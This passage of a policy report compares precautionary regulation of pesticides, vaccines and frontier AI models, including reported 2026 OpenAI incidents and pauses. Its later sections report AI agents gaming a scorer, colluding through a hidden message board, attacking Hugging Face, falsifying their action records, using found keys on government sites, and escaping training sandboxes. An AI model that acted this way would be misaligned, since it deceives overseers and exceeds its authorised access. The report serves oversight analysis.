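| Mythos | Vetted defenders and life scientists | 30 days of records by default | Proof of identity, suitable work, stronger security |
| GPT-5.6 in preview | About 20 partners | Answers as the model writes them; patterns across an account | Government tests and partners' feedback |
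| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Vetted defenders in the stricter of two tiers | Continuous monitoring | Identity checks, a binding agreement, hardware security keys |

None of these arrangements has an equivalent of the significant new use rule. A third developer that built a model as good at hacking as Mythos would not have to follow the same conditions or even notify the government first. The White House official pointed out that the June executive order bars mandatory licensing before release. Competitors can therefore avoid the burdens taken on by the first developers to act cautiously, which is what the chemical rule prevents. Requiring developers to give notice would be a modest remedy, but Congress would probably have to create the requirement.

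The conditions also apply mainly to customers. Vetting customers could not have stopped OpenAI's own agents from attacking Hugging Face. As with GenX, the harm came by a route the limits didn't cover. A conditional release should also set conditions on how the developer itself uses and tests the model.

### Whether vetting favors large firms

Selective access makes AI companies the "kingmakers" of cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. When the government let Mythos 5 return in June, the approved institutions included many Fortune 500 companies, according to a source quoted in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 returns as US clears access* (2026).

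It makes sense to start with large organizations because a flaw that Microsoft fixes in Windows no longer threatens the thousands of small businesses that install the update. Large companies are also easier to identify and usually better at protecting an account from thieves. But a small hospital may run old software that no large company maintains, and it can't fix that software's flaws without a tool to find them. A security start-up's established competitors may also get months to build products on a model the start-up can't use.

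Anthropic's main answer is to share the model's results without giving direct access to the model. For example, a hospital could use a security product that runs Mythos in the background and returns only suggested repairs, so nobody at the hospital could ask Mythos to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announces $35 million in credits for organizations that help secure open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. OpenAI's similar partner program includes IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike.

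This is a good answer for the hospital but not for the start-up. Anthropic was already building such products with partners in August, yet in October it was not reviewing other companies' applications to build them. Developers also have a commercial interest in whom they admit, because they are choosing customers as well as managing a risk. Published criteria leave less room for favoritism. Anthropic has published some, and it aims to answer applications within seven business days. An outside reviewer for rejected applicants would reduce favoritism further.

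### What a limited release can miss

A small group of users can reveal common problems but not rare ones. Suppose that 20 partners use a model for 50,000 sessions and nothing dangerous happens. Under the statistical "rule of three", if no event occurs in n independent trials, the highest rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is about 3/n, which here is 6 in 100,000. If the public then uses the model for 100 million sessions a month, that rate would mean about 6,000 dangerous sessions a month.

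The real uncertainty is larger because sessions at the same company resemble one another, and because vetted partners, like the hospital technicians in the earlier example, are not attackers. A longer preview with the same partners would lower the calculated limit but would not make it much more relevant to the public.

The same preview would also provide plenty of data on needless refusals, one of the things OpenAI said it wanted to learn about. If filters wrongly interrupted 5% of sessions, the partners would see about 2,500 cases, more than enough for engineers to work on. A limited release is therefore a sound way to reduce needless refusals. Testing how well the safeguards resist attack still requires paid attackers, and Amazon's discovery suggests that 1,000 hours of attempts may not be enough.

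Developers could learn more if they chose some participants at random. Suppose 400 qualified small organizations apply for 200 places and a lottery decides who gets in first. After two months, the developer could compare how many serious flaws each group had fixed, much as RECOVERY compared patients with and without hydroxychloroquine. It would learn whether access helps defenders, which is the main argument for giving it to them. The lottery would also give small applicants an equal chance without lobbying. The developer would still learn little about attackers. To limit what attackers can do at first, it could cap new accounts, much like the speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo propose, and raise the cap only after staff have investigated the misuse found so far.

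## Provisional bans and the duty to keep gathering evidence

A provisional ban keeps a product off the market while somebody collects the missing evidence, whereas conditional permission lets people use it in the meantime. A slow investigation under a ban hurts the product's makers and would-be users rather than the people it might harm, so the authority behind the ban may have little reason to hurry. World trade law addresses this problem by letting a government restrict imports on incomplete evidence only if it keeps looking for more.

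### Four conditions in trade law

The World Trade Organization's agreement on food, animal and plant health, usually called the SPS Agreement, took effect in 1995. According to a course by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the agreement aims to reconcile free trade with protecting health. A government can choose how much protection it wants, but it normally has to base a restriction on a risk assessment. This requirement makes it harder to keep out foreign apples merely to help local growers.

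Article 5.7 is the exception for cases in which "relevant scientific evidence is insufficient". In *Japan* (1999), the WTO's Appellate Body read the article as setting four conditions. The evidence must be insufficient, and the government must base its measure on the pertinent information it has, which can include other countries' rules. The government must also seek the additional information it needs for a more objective risk assessment, and review the measure within a reasonable period of time. A measure that fails any of these conditions loses the protection of Article 5.7.

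The article sets no maximum duration. The length of a reasonable period depends on the circumstances, including how hard the missing information is to get.

### How trade panels have applied the conditions

The 1999 case concerned the codling moth, a fruit pest. Japan let in American fruit only after tests showed that fumigation killed the moth, and it demanded new tests for every variety of apple, cherry or nectarine. Japan argued that fumigation might work less well on some varieties than on others, but it had not collected information on whether differences between varieties mattered. That information was fairly easy to get, so the Appellate Body agreed that nearly four years without a review was too long.

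Japan lost again in 2003, over fire blight, a bacterial disease of fruit trees. It had accepted American apples only from inspected orchards surrounded by a 500-meter buffer zone. The WTO Appellate Body held that evidence is insufficient only when it does not allow an adequate risk assessment, and that scientific uncertainty alone does not make it insufficient. Scientists had studied fire blight for about two hundred years and had plenty of evidence, most of which suggested that ripe, healthy apples do not spread the disease.

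Prevost (2005) calls the requirements rigorous yet realistic, and sees them as a guard against protectionism. Lang (2008) worries that the case law could make it hard for governments to design food safety rules that are both effective and lawful. A 2006 panel decision on genetically modified crops gives this worry some support. Six European countries had banned crops that the EU's own scientists had already assessed. The panel held that these assessments showed that the evidence was sufficient, so the bans could not rely on Article 5.7. This meant that a government that distrusted an existing assessment had a weaker case for a provisional ban than a government with no assessment.

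The Appellate Body relaxed this approach in *US – Continued Suspension* (2008), part of a long dispute over hormone-treated beef. The EU had provisionally banned meat from cattle treated with any of five growth hormones that international experts considered safe. A panel had demanded a "critical mass" of new evidence before it would treat the old evidence as insufficient. The Appellate Body rejected this test as too strict and held that new findings could be enough if they cast doubt on whether the older research still allowed an objective assessment of the risk.

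It also said that a government should identify the specific gaps in the evidence and the steps it will take to fill them, though it need not promise that the research will succeed. Regulators in other fields could easily copy this requirement, because outsiders can check whether a regulator has started the studies it listed, even if they can't judge whether it has looked hard enough for evidence.

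### The EU's General Food Law

The closest European equivalent is Article 7 of the EU's General Food Law, *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002). It applies when an assessment of the available information identifies a possible harm to health but "scientific uncertainty persists".

| | WTO Article 5.7 | General Food Law Article 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Too little evidence for an adequate risk assessment | A possible harm and continuing scientific uncertainty |
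| Duty to gather evidence | The government must seek it | Not assigned to anyone |
| Strictness | Limited by other articles | Proportionate, and no more restrictive of trade than necessary |
| Review | Within a reasonable period | Within a reasonable period that depends on the risk and the evidence needed |

The European condition for provisional measures is easier to meet than the WTO's. An authority with many conflicting studies could satisfy Article 7 and still lose at the WTO, because those studies might be sufficient for a risk assessment. Article 7 is weaker on follow-up, since measures last "pending further scientific information" that no one in particular is required to produce.

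Authorities cannot use Article 7 to get around stricter conditions in other laws. In 2013, Italy banned a type of genetically modified maize and prosecuted Giorgio Fidenato, a farmer who planted it anyway. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the law on genetically modified food allowed emergency measures only where a serious risk was likely, so Italy could not rely on the mere uncertainty that Article 7 requires.

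### Three insecticides and the evidence on bees

The EU's best-known provisional ban relied on pesticide law instead. It covered clothianidin, imidacloprid and thiamethoxam, three of the insecticides called neonicotinoids. Farmers usually plant seeds coated with them, and the growing plant absorbs the chemical into its leaves, pollen and nectar.

In spring 2008, dust from badly coated maize seed damaged about 11,500 honeybee colonies in southwestern Germany. The cause of that accident was clear, but it was harder to tell whether the small doses bees encountered in ordinary fields also harmed them. In 2012, French researchers fitted honeybees with radio tags and found that a nonlethal dose of thiamethoxam made them more likely to get lost on the way home. A British team found that bumblebee colonies exposed to imidacloprid produced 85% fewer queens. Critics replied that the doses were unrealistically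 high.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reported on all three chemicals in January 2013. Greenpeace (2013), which campaigned for a ban, summarized the reports as showing high acute risks from dust, from pollen and nectar, and from the droplets that maize plants exude. Fieldfisher's *Member states remain divided on Commission proposal for two year ban* (2013) reports that EFSA also found a low risk from some routes of exposure and could not finish some assessments because of gaps in the data.

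Thirteen member states supported restrictions in a first vote, nine opposed them and five abstained, which was short of the required majority. A second vote also fell short, so the decision passed to the European Commission. The Commission applied a much lower standard than proof of harm, concluding that a high risk to bees "cannot be excluded except by imposing further restrictions".

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 485/2013* (2013) banned most uses of the three chemicals on crops that attract bees, such as rapeseed and sunflowers, from December 2013. Farmers could still use them in greenhouses and on winter cereals. The manufacturers had until the end of 2014 to supply missing data, including on wild bees and on crops later grown in the same soil.

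The restrictions had no end date. The Commission had promised only to begin a review within two years, though many people called the measure a two-year ban.

### From a partial ban to an outdoor ban

The European Commission asked EFSA to start the review on February 11, 2015. EFSA published its conclusions on February 28, 2018, more than four years after the restrictions took effect. If the restrictions had expired after two years, farmers could have used the chemicals again for over two years before the review was finished.

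The evidence improved in the meantime. A Swedish field experiment in 2015 found that rapeseed grown from treated seed reduced the number of wild bees and slowed the growth of bumblebee colonies, but found no significant effect on honeybee colonies. Regulators had mostly tested honeybees, the hardier insect. A larger experiment in 2017, partly funded by the manufacturers Bayer and Syngenta, had results that varied by country. In Hungary, honeybee colonies near clothianidin-treated fields were 24% smaller the following spring, while German colonies survived the winter unharmed.

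EFSA reviewed more than 1,500 studies and confirmed that most outdoor uses posed a risk to bees. It also found that all field uses of clothianidin posed a risk through later crops. This justified a wider ban, because exempting a crop that bees avoid does not protect them if the chemical stays in the soil and enters the next crop. The companies had provided no data on forest nurseries. This made a ban more likely, because the Commission concluded in its clothianidin regulation that a risk to bees there could not be excluded.

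In April 2018, sixteen member states voted to ban all outdoor uses, and the Commission adopted the rules in May. The provisional ban led to a final decision after about five years.

The ban also had side effects that the review was not designed to find. Researchers at the Commission's research center surveyed farmers in eight regions and found that many had switched to other insecticides, often pyrethroid sprays. Pyrethroids can kill bees too, so a requirement to study only the suspect product misses some of a ban's effects.

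### Court challenges and emergency exemptions

Bayer and Syngenta challenged the 2013 restrictions in the EU's General Court. The court upheld the restrictions on May 17, 2018, about three weeks after the member states had voted to widen them. It held that the Commission could act on new evidence of risk without waiting for complete certainty. The Court of Justice rejected Bayer's appeal in 2021.

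On the same day in 2018, the General Court struck down most of a similar restriction on fipronil, an insecticide made by BASF, because the Commission had failed to assess the consequences of restricting it or leaving it alone. An authority relying on the precautionary principle can therefore act before the science is complete, but it must still consider the consequences of acting and of not acting. It can estimate these roughly even while the science is in dispute.

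Member states also granted exemptions under EU pesticide law, which lets them allow a banned product for up to 120 days when farmers cannot control a pest in any other reasonable way. Several did so repeatedly for sugar beet, which aphids infect with damaging viruses. In 2021, EFSA examined 17 of these exemptions from eleven countries and judged them all justified. They had a reasonable basis, since farmers harvest sugar beet before it flowers, so bees do not visit the crop itself. But a member state that grants an exemption because farmers need it every spring is in effect disagreeing with the scope of the ban. In January 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that member states could not use the procedure to allow treated seeds that EU law expressly prohibits.

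### Eleven years to an emergency order

DCPA, a herbicide sold as Dacthal, stayed on the American market while its maker still had to provide evidence. Farmers had used it since the late 1950s, mostly on crops such as broccoli and onions. Mother Jones' *The EPA Is Enacting a Historic Pesticide Ban* reports that the EU banned it in 2009. By 1999, the EPA had seen signs that DCPA affected the thyroid glands of rats, according to the order in the Federal Register (2024).

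In 2013, the EPA required the sole manufacturer, AMVAC, to provide more than 20 studies within three years. The most important compared thyroid effects in adult animals and their young. The following history of that study comes from the EPA's own account.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2013 | EPA demands the studies |
| January 2016 | The deadline passes without the thyroid study |
| April 2022 | EPA announces that it intends to suspend DCPA over missing data |
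| August 2022 | AMVAC submits the thyroid study |
| May 2023 | EPA's assessment finds serious risks to unborn babies |
| August 2023 | EPA suspends the ingredient because other studies are still missing |
| November 2023 | EPA lifts this suspension after AMVAC supplies enough data |
| April 2024 | EPA warns the public, and AMVAC stops sales |
| August 6, 2024 | EPA issues an emergency order against all DCPA products |
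| October 22, 2024 | EPA cancels them permanently |

The thyroid study was more than six and a half years late. It found that 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight a day disturbed thyroid hormones in rat fetuses, while ten times that dose had no harmful effect on the mothers' thyroids. The EPA estimated that workers who handled DCPA could be exposed to as much as 2.42 milligrams. In humans, disturbed thyroid hormones before birth can impair brain development for life. Under the label rules, workers had to stay out of a treated field for 12 hours, but the EPA found that fields remained unsafe for many tasks for 25 days or more.

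In November 2023, the EPA ended a suspension six months after its own assessment had found serious risks to unborn babies. The suspension was a penalty for missing data, so AMVAC could end it by delivering the data, whatever they showed. A regulator that wants a study to protect people has to make ending the suspension depend on what the study finds.

To act on the result, the EPA needed a different power. Cancelling a pesticide can take years if the company contests it. The EPA can suspend sales during that time if it finds an "imminent hazard", and can do so without first holding a hearing if serious harm is likely before one could be held. It had not used this emergency power for almost 40 years. It also had to weigh risks against benefits, which a court had earlier called a "rough and ready balancing". DCPA was valuable to growers of bok choy and kale, who had few alternatives, but much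 less valuable to growers of transplanted broccoli. The EPA considered narrower limits and concluded that no workable combination of them would make DCPA safe enough.

AMVAC's parent company, American Vanguard (2024), objected that the EPA had acted on a single rodent study and on potential rather than reported harm. The objection about reported harm is weak, because a child with a slightly lower IQ would show no sign that a herbicide was the cause. The objection about the single study would be a good argument for another study if the company had delivered this one on time. American Vanguard says it acted in good faith and completed the vast majority of nearly 90 studies. It also describes the thyroid test as complex and relatively new, which may explain some of the delay. The EPA was also responsible for some of the delay, since it took two years to ban the product after receiving the study.

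### How delay can reward a company

A company can profit from a late study whether or not it means to. Suppose a product earns $10 million a year and its maker sees a 60% chance that a required study will end its sales. Each year of delay is then worth an average of $6 million to the company. If the maker sees only a 5% chance of a bad result, a year of delay is worth $500,000. Companies with more reason to expect a bad result therefore gain more from delay. Even after a fine of $2 million a year, the first company would still expect to gain $4 million from each year of delay.

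A regulator can reverse this incentive by assuming the worst plausible result until the company submits the study, much as the Commission did with forest nurseries. The company then loses money every month it delays. This would be unfair to a company whose laboratory has real trouble with a new method, so the regulator might grant one extension and cap sales during that time.

Under a provisional ban, the company already wants a quick answer, while the regulator can wait. The deadline for gathering evidence should apply to whoever benefits from delay, which is the company while its product is on sale and the regulator while the product is banned. This is, in effect, why Article 5.7 gives the duty to the government, although a company that holds the relevant records should have to hand them over in either case.

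### A study of 88 alleged false alarms

Even a well-run provisional ban may turn out to have been unnecessary. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Steffen Foss Hansen, Martin Krayer von Krauss and Joel Tickner tried to find out how common such mistakes are. They collected 88 alleged regulatory false alarms from the literature and from experts on regulation, then compared each with later scientific knowledge.

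They judged only four to be genuine: American measures against a corn disease, the 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, and restrictions on irradiated food as a danger to consumers. They sorted the others into cases where the risk was real, where scientists had not settled the question, where the authorities had never regulated the alleged risk, where critics had defined the risk too narrowly, and where reducing one risk had increased another.

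The study is a good answer to critics who present long lists of supposed false alarms. But its sample consists of measures that somebody chose to criticize, so 4 out of 88, or about 5%, is not the share of all precautionary measures that prove unnecessary. Suppose governments adopted 1,000 such measures and 200 were mistakes. If critics wrote about 10 of the mistakes and 78 of the sound measures, the same method would find that 11% of the alleged false alarms were genuine, although 20% of all the measures were mistakes. If critics chose differently, the method could just as easily overstate the true share.

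The classification also favors regulation. A disputed case counts as a false alarm only after scientists have cleared the product, and it is very hard to prove that something is harmless. A ban can make this harder by ending the exposure that researchers would study. Tickner had earlier co-edited a book on putting the precautionary principle into practice. That is no reason to dismiss the results, but a team skeptical of the principle might have sorted the unsettled cases differently.

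The study also cannot show how large a burden false alarms impose, because it counts every case equally. In 1976, the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a flu pandemic that never came, and the vaccine gave about one in 100,000 of them a paralyzing nerve disease. The burden was much smaller with saccharin, where Congress blocked a proposed ban and required a warning label. A single very damaging mistake could outweigh dozens of sound measures, and even a measure against a real risk can impose a burden greater than the harm it prevents. The three researchers conclude that false alarms are not a reasonable argument against using the precautionary principle, but a count of cases is not enough to support that conclusion.

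### Late lessons from early warnings

The European Environment Agency studied the opposite mistake in *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). Its fourteen cases show how long authorities can take to act on evidence they already have. A British factory inspector warned about asbestos dust in 1898, but an EU-wide ban did not take effect until 2005. A 1953 trial showed that the hormone DES did not prevent miscarriages, but American doctors kept prescribing it to pregnant women until 1971, when researchers linked it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters. A second volume in 2013 added more cases, including France's 1999 suspension of the insecticide imidacloprid on sunflowers, fourteen years before the EU restricted it.

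Critics complained that the agency had picked warnings that came true. Its cases show that disasters often follow ignored warnings, but not how often ignoring a warning leads to disaster. The agency had anticipated this complaint and wrote in the first volume that it had invited critics to contribute their strongest examples of false alarms. The critics pointed to a booklet with about 25, but on closer examination offered fewer than six for the report. The second volume includes a chapter by Hansen and Tickner on their 88 cases.

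That chapter does not solve the problem, because it adds a sample of suspected mistakes to a sample of confirmed disasters, and neither represents early warnings in general. To learn how often warnings prove right, somebody would have to record every warning when it is made and check it later. *Late lessons* is more convincing on the reasons for delay. The DES case, for instance, shows that doctors may keep using a product long after its benefits have been disproved, even though a small risk would then justify stopping.

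### What carries over to AI

The SPS Agreement does not cover AI models, so Article 5.7 does not bind governments that restrict them, but they could still adopt its conditions. The Commission's power to order interim measures against AI models comes with no duty to gather evidence, and the American suspension of Anthropic's models came with none either. Either authority could publish a list of what it does not know, the test that would settle each point and the date by which it expects a result, without revealing how to bypass a safeguard.

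The DCPA case is just as relevant, because AI developers hold much of the evidence about their own models. A developer that must report on a suspected flaw should face a restriction that tightens if the report is late. The restriction should end when the results are good enough, not simply when the report arrives.

The greatest difference is that AI models are replaced much faster than pesticides. DCPA was the same molecule in 2024 as in the 1950s, so a rat study was still useful after a six-year delay. EFSA spent three years reviewing neonicotinoids, and farmers still wanted to use them when it finished. A three-year review of an AI model would probably end long after the developer had withdrawn it. A "reasonable period" for AI therefore has to be weeks or a few months, which rules out the slow, thorough studies that settled both pesticide cases.

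Delay also becomes more valuable to the developer. If a model earns most of its revenue in its first six months, a two-month extension for a late test covers a third of that time. The developer may then deliver the results when it no longer minds losing the product.

A developer can repair an AI model. AMVAC, by contrast, could offer better gloves and wider buffer zones but could not change what DCPA does to a fetus. The regulator should therefore review a provisional ban on a model whenever the developer submits a repair, as well as on a fixed date. It would have to retest the repaired model, because fixing one flaw can introduce another.

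Toxicologists also have an accepted method for setting a limit for people from a dose in rats, even if companies dispute the safety margins. AI evaluators have no such method, so an authority may reach the end of a provisional ban knowing that a new filter works but not how much harm the ban prevented.

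## Pauses after an incident and the decision to resume

A pause after an incident is easier to justify than a provisional ban, which usually begins with a suspicion. Once something has gone wrong, nobody has to show that an incident is possible. It is harder to decide when to resume.

Such a pause has six stages. Somebody detects the incident, reports it, and stops the activity that caused it. Investigators look for the cause, engineers repair it, and somebody decides to resume. The stages can overlap, and rushing one can spoil another. For example, engineers who rebuild a computer system on the first night may erase the records investigators need to find out what happened.

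### Reporting deadlines and what follows a report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act will require similar reports to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services from January 1, 2027. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems to national authorities, but it will have little effect until December 2027, when the main rules on those systems begin to apply.

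| Law | Deadline for the report | What the report sets off |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No power to restrict a model |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | No power to restrict a model |
| Article 73 | 15 days, 10 days after a death, or 2 days for the gravest disruption of critical infrastructure | The authority must take appropriate measures within 7 days, up to a recall |

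The two American states can fine a developer that fails to report, but the agency that receives a report cannot order anyone to stop. A state that wants a model stopped has to persuade a judge, as Florida is trying to do. Only the European article requires an authority to act. It also protects evidence by requiring a company to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the search for causes.

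Under a separate European rule, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Under a voluntary code of practice, this means within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission can then request information or a restriction.

Under each of these laws, the deadline runs from when the company learns of the incident, so shortening it does not speed up detection. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI staff told a security conference in August that the company's agents had worked together for months before they attacked Hugging Face. The agents had left one another notes on a message board that OpenAI's employees did not know about, so a 24-hour deadline would have made no difference during those months.

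### The pause after the Hugging Face attack

The attack grew out of a test of hacking skills that OpenAI ran in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. OpenAI soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided case by case which other work could restart.

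OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, on its latest models intended for release. This pause lasted two weeks and was over by August 18, but OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run and much of the work on an upcoming model called Astra were still on hold then. Smaller training runs and tests went ahead. OpenAI wrote in a newsletter that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

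The attack was only one reason OpenAI slowed down. It also could not rule out that Astra, which had played no part in the July attack, had a "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model at that level can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The two concerns call for different conditions for resuming. After an escape, the developer has to show that its test environment is now secure, whereas a finding about ability requires it to show that its safeguards would contain a stronger model than any it has contained before. OpenAI treated the two together and said that it would gather more evidence of aligned behavior before starting the largest run, but did not say how much would be enough.

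It was more precise about future incidents. Before July, its monitoring had not covered every run in which a model used tools. The new system checks signals inside the model as the model produces each piece of text, then passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts three teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

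OpenAI's rule is a well-designed interim measure, with a clear trigger and a short time limit. It puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, as the strong precautionary principle requires, but an engineer can meet that burden. Its weakness is that OpenAI can change it at any time, and outsiders would not necessarily know.

When OpenAI announced these changes, the two-week pause was already over and the company had not yet published a full technical account of the attack. Fortune noted that the lack of a full account made it difficult to say whether the new protocols were adequate.

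### Six days of outside investigation

The first independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, came out on August 26. In it, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, a safety laboratory. OpenAI did not pay METR but provided about $400,000 worth of free use of its models.

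Investigators found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer into passing them. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

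Stronger containment would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, but it would not have removed their reason for cheating. OpenAI says it is also improving its training to discourage models from exploiting weaknesses in how it grades them. This addresses the cause more directly but is much harder to verify.

The investigators also found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record, always on a small scale. Investigators who rely on such records therefore have to check whether they are genuine.

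It is unclear whether this behavior made the attack reportable under California's SB 53. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require injuries, deaths or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The falsified records support reporting the attack under this fourth category. But the agents' deception was mostly aimed at a scorer, and OpenAI could argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitor. A law meant to give early warning should clearly cover the most serious known incident of this kind.

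Access was the investigation's great strength, and it improved only because the investigators kept asking. OpenAI first invited them for two days. They returned in early August to clarify how OpenAI had assembled the data, and again in mid-August after pointing out that the data were incomplete. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, so many and so long that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

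The terms also limited the investigation, which covered mainly the week from July 7 to July 13 and left out earlier incidents in training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the report, though Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in cases they mark in the text. They also say they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of their wording. They stand by their conclusions, and the admission makes the report more credible, but it is also a good reason not to let investigators' access depend on a company's invitation.

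The investigation's most important omission was OpenAI's planned repairs, which were outside the agreed scope. The investigators could explain what the agents had done, but they had not examined whether it was safe to resume. METR has since called for investigators to also assess whether a developer's planned countermeasures address the root causes. The Decoder reports that such investigations could take weeks or months, though narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

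*Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026), a Center for Strategic and International Studies commentary on what the US government should do, argues that the attack exposed deep flaws in AI companies' security and in how governments oversee the companies. OpenAI can repair its own networks during a pause, but it cannot give anyone else the authority to inspect them. The "kill switch" bill in Congress would let the government order a shutdown, but it does not say what conditions must be met to end one.

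### The second pause and its two explanations

OpenAI paused again on September 25, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions on federal government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In one, agents found and used developer keys for the Department of Education's data, though they collected only public information. In another, agents took freely available material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. The commission said nobody had accessed nonpublic information, and the department found no evidence of an effect on its website or databases.

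In October, OpenAI gave a different reason for the pause. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it paused because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet in September. Both explanations may be true, but they call for different repairs. Closing off the internet during training deals with the configuration error but does little about agents that are allowed to browse government websites and then do more than anyone asked.

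The pause covered training of the most capable models, and customers could keep using the models already on sale. On September 28, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior. The delay addressed the conduct seen on government websites more directly than the training pause did.

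OpenAI had said that it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It resumed on October 1, after a six-day pause. No one outside a company can check an exit condition that depends on the company's own confidence, and OpenAI did not publish its detailed evidence until October 23.

That evidence was better than what OpenAI had offered in August. Before resuming, OpenAI had moved training into an environment without internet access and had teams of its own AI agents try to break out. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these agents found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. The last of these is especially relevant because communication between agents had made the July attack possible. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws. The exercise also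 uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, whose maintainers have since released a corrected version.

OpenAI published the failures its tests found, which gives readers some reason to think the tests were serious, but it also designed the exercise, ran it and judged the results. A day before the post appeared, METR and Redwood said that an earlier trial review had found several other vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its working safeguards. Reuters reported that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

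### Eleven days without one vaccine

American health agencies made a comparable decision on April 13, 2021, when the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. Six women between 18 and 48 had developed rare brain clots together with low platelet levels, and one had died. Nearly seven million people had received the vaccine.

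The agencies said they would use the pause to review the cases and to tell doctors how to recognize and treat the condition, because heparin, a common treatment for clots, could make it worse. The pause was therefore useful even if the risk turned out to be as small as it looked.

A committee of outside experts that advises the CDC met in public the next day and decided it did not yet know enough to vote. It met again on April 23. By then, the CDC had confirmed 15 cases among about eight million recipients. All 15 patients were women, and 13 were under 50. The known rate had roughly doubled in ten days, partly because doctors now knew what to look for. For every million doses given to women aged 18 to 49, the CDC expected seven clotting cases and estimated that the vaccine would prevent 297 hospital admissions and six deaths from COVID-19.

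The committee voted ten to four, with one abstention, to resume recommending the vaccine for all adults. Some who voted against wanted a stronger warning for younger women. The agencies ended the pause that evening, on its eleventh day, and added a warning about the clots.

Regulators kept tracking cases of the rare clotting disorder after they allowed use of the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine to resume in April 2021. In May 2022, after 60 confirmed cases and nine deaths, the FDA limited the vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take a different one. The decision to resume had been reasonable on the evidence available at the time, and the agency changed its position when it had more evidence and people had safer alternatives.

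### What the pause did to public confidence

YouGov found that the share of Americans who considered the Johnson & Johnson vaccine safe fell from 52% just before the pause in its use to 37% just after it. Later that month, the health research organization KFF found that 46% were confident in its safety, compared with 69% for each of the two other vaccines in use. About one in five unvaccinated adults told KFF that the news had changed their minds about vaccination in some way.

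Yet in the same KFF survey, 64% of adults overall had received a vaccine or wanted one as soon as possible, up slightly from 61% in March. In an Axios-Ipsos poll, nearly nine in ten people who had heard of the pause thought it was the responsible decision.

Daily vaccinations peaked in mid-April and then declined. Some commentators blamed the pause, and the timing fits, but demand would probably have fallen anyway because many of the people most eager for a vaccine had already had one. The whole country paused at once, so there were no unaffected states to compare with.

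These results are easier to reconcile if people approved of the agencies' caution and trusted the other vaccines as much as before, but still avoided the one with the warning. The pause probably did lasting damage to that vaccine and much less to vaccination in general. A pause by an AI developer may similarly improve its reputation for honesty while making customers more wary of the model. The company would then have a commercial reason to keep the next pause quiet.

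### What a credible resumption needs

| | Johnson & Johnson vaccine | OpenAI, first pause | OpenAI, second pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | All use, on federal advice | Some research runs, and two weeks of reinforcement learning on the latest models | Training of the most capable models |
| Who checked the case for resuming | Government scientists and an outside committee | OpenAI | OpenAI |
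| Who decided | FDA and CDC | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| When detailed evidence came out | Before the decision | After the decision | 22 days after the decision |

The health agencies asked whether the vaccine's benefits still outweighed the risk of clots, and for whom. OpenAI could have set itself an equally clear question in September, such as whether a skilled team with a fixed amount of time and computing power could get a model from the training environment to the internet. Choosing such a question before anyone knows the result fixes the standard, so a company under pressure to restart can't quietly lower it.

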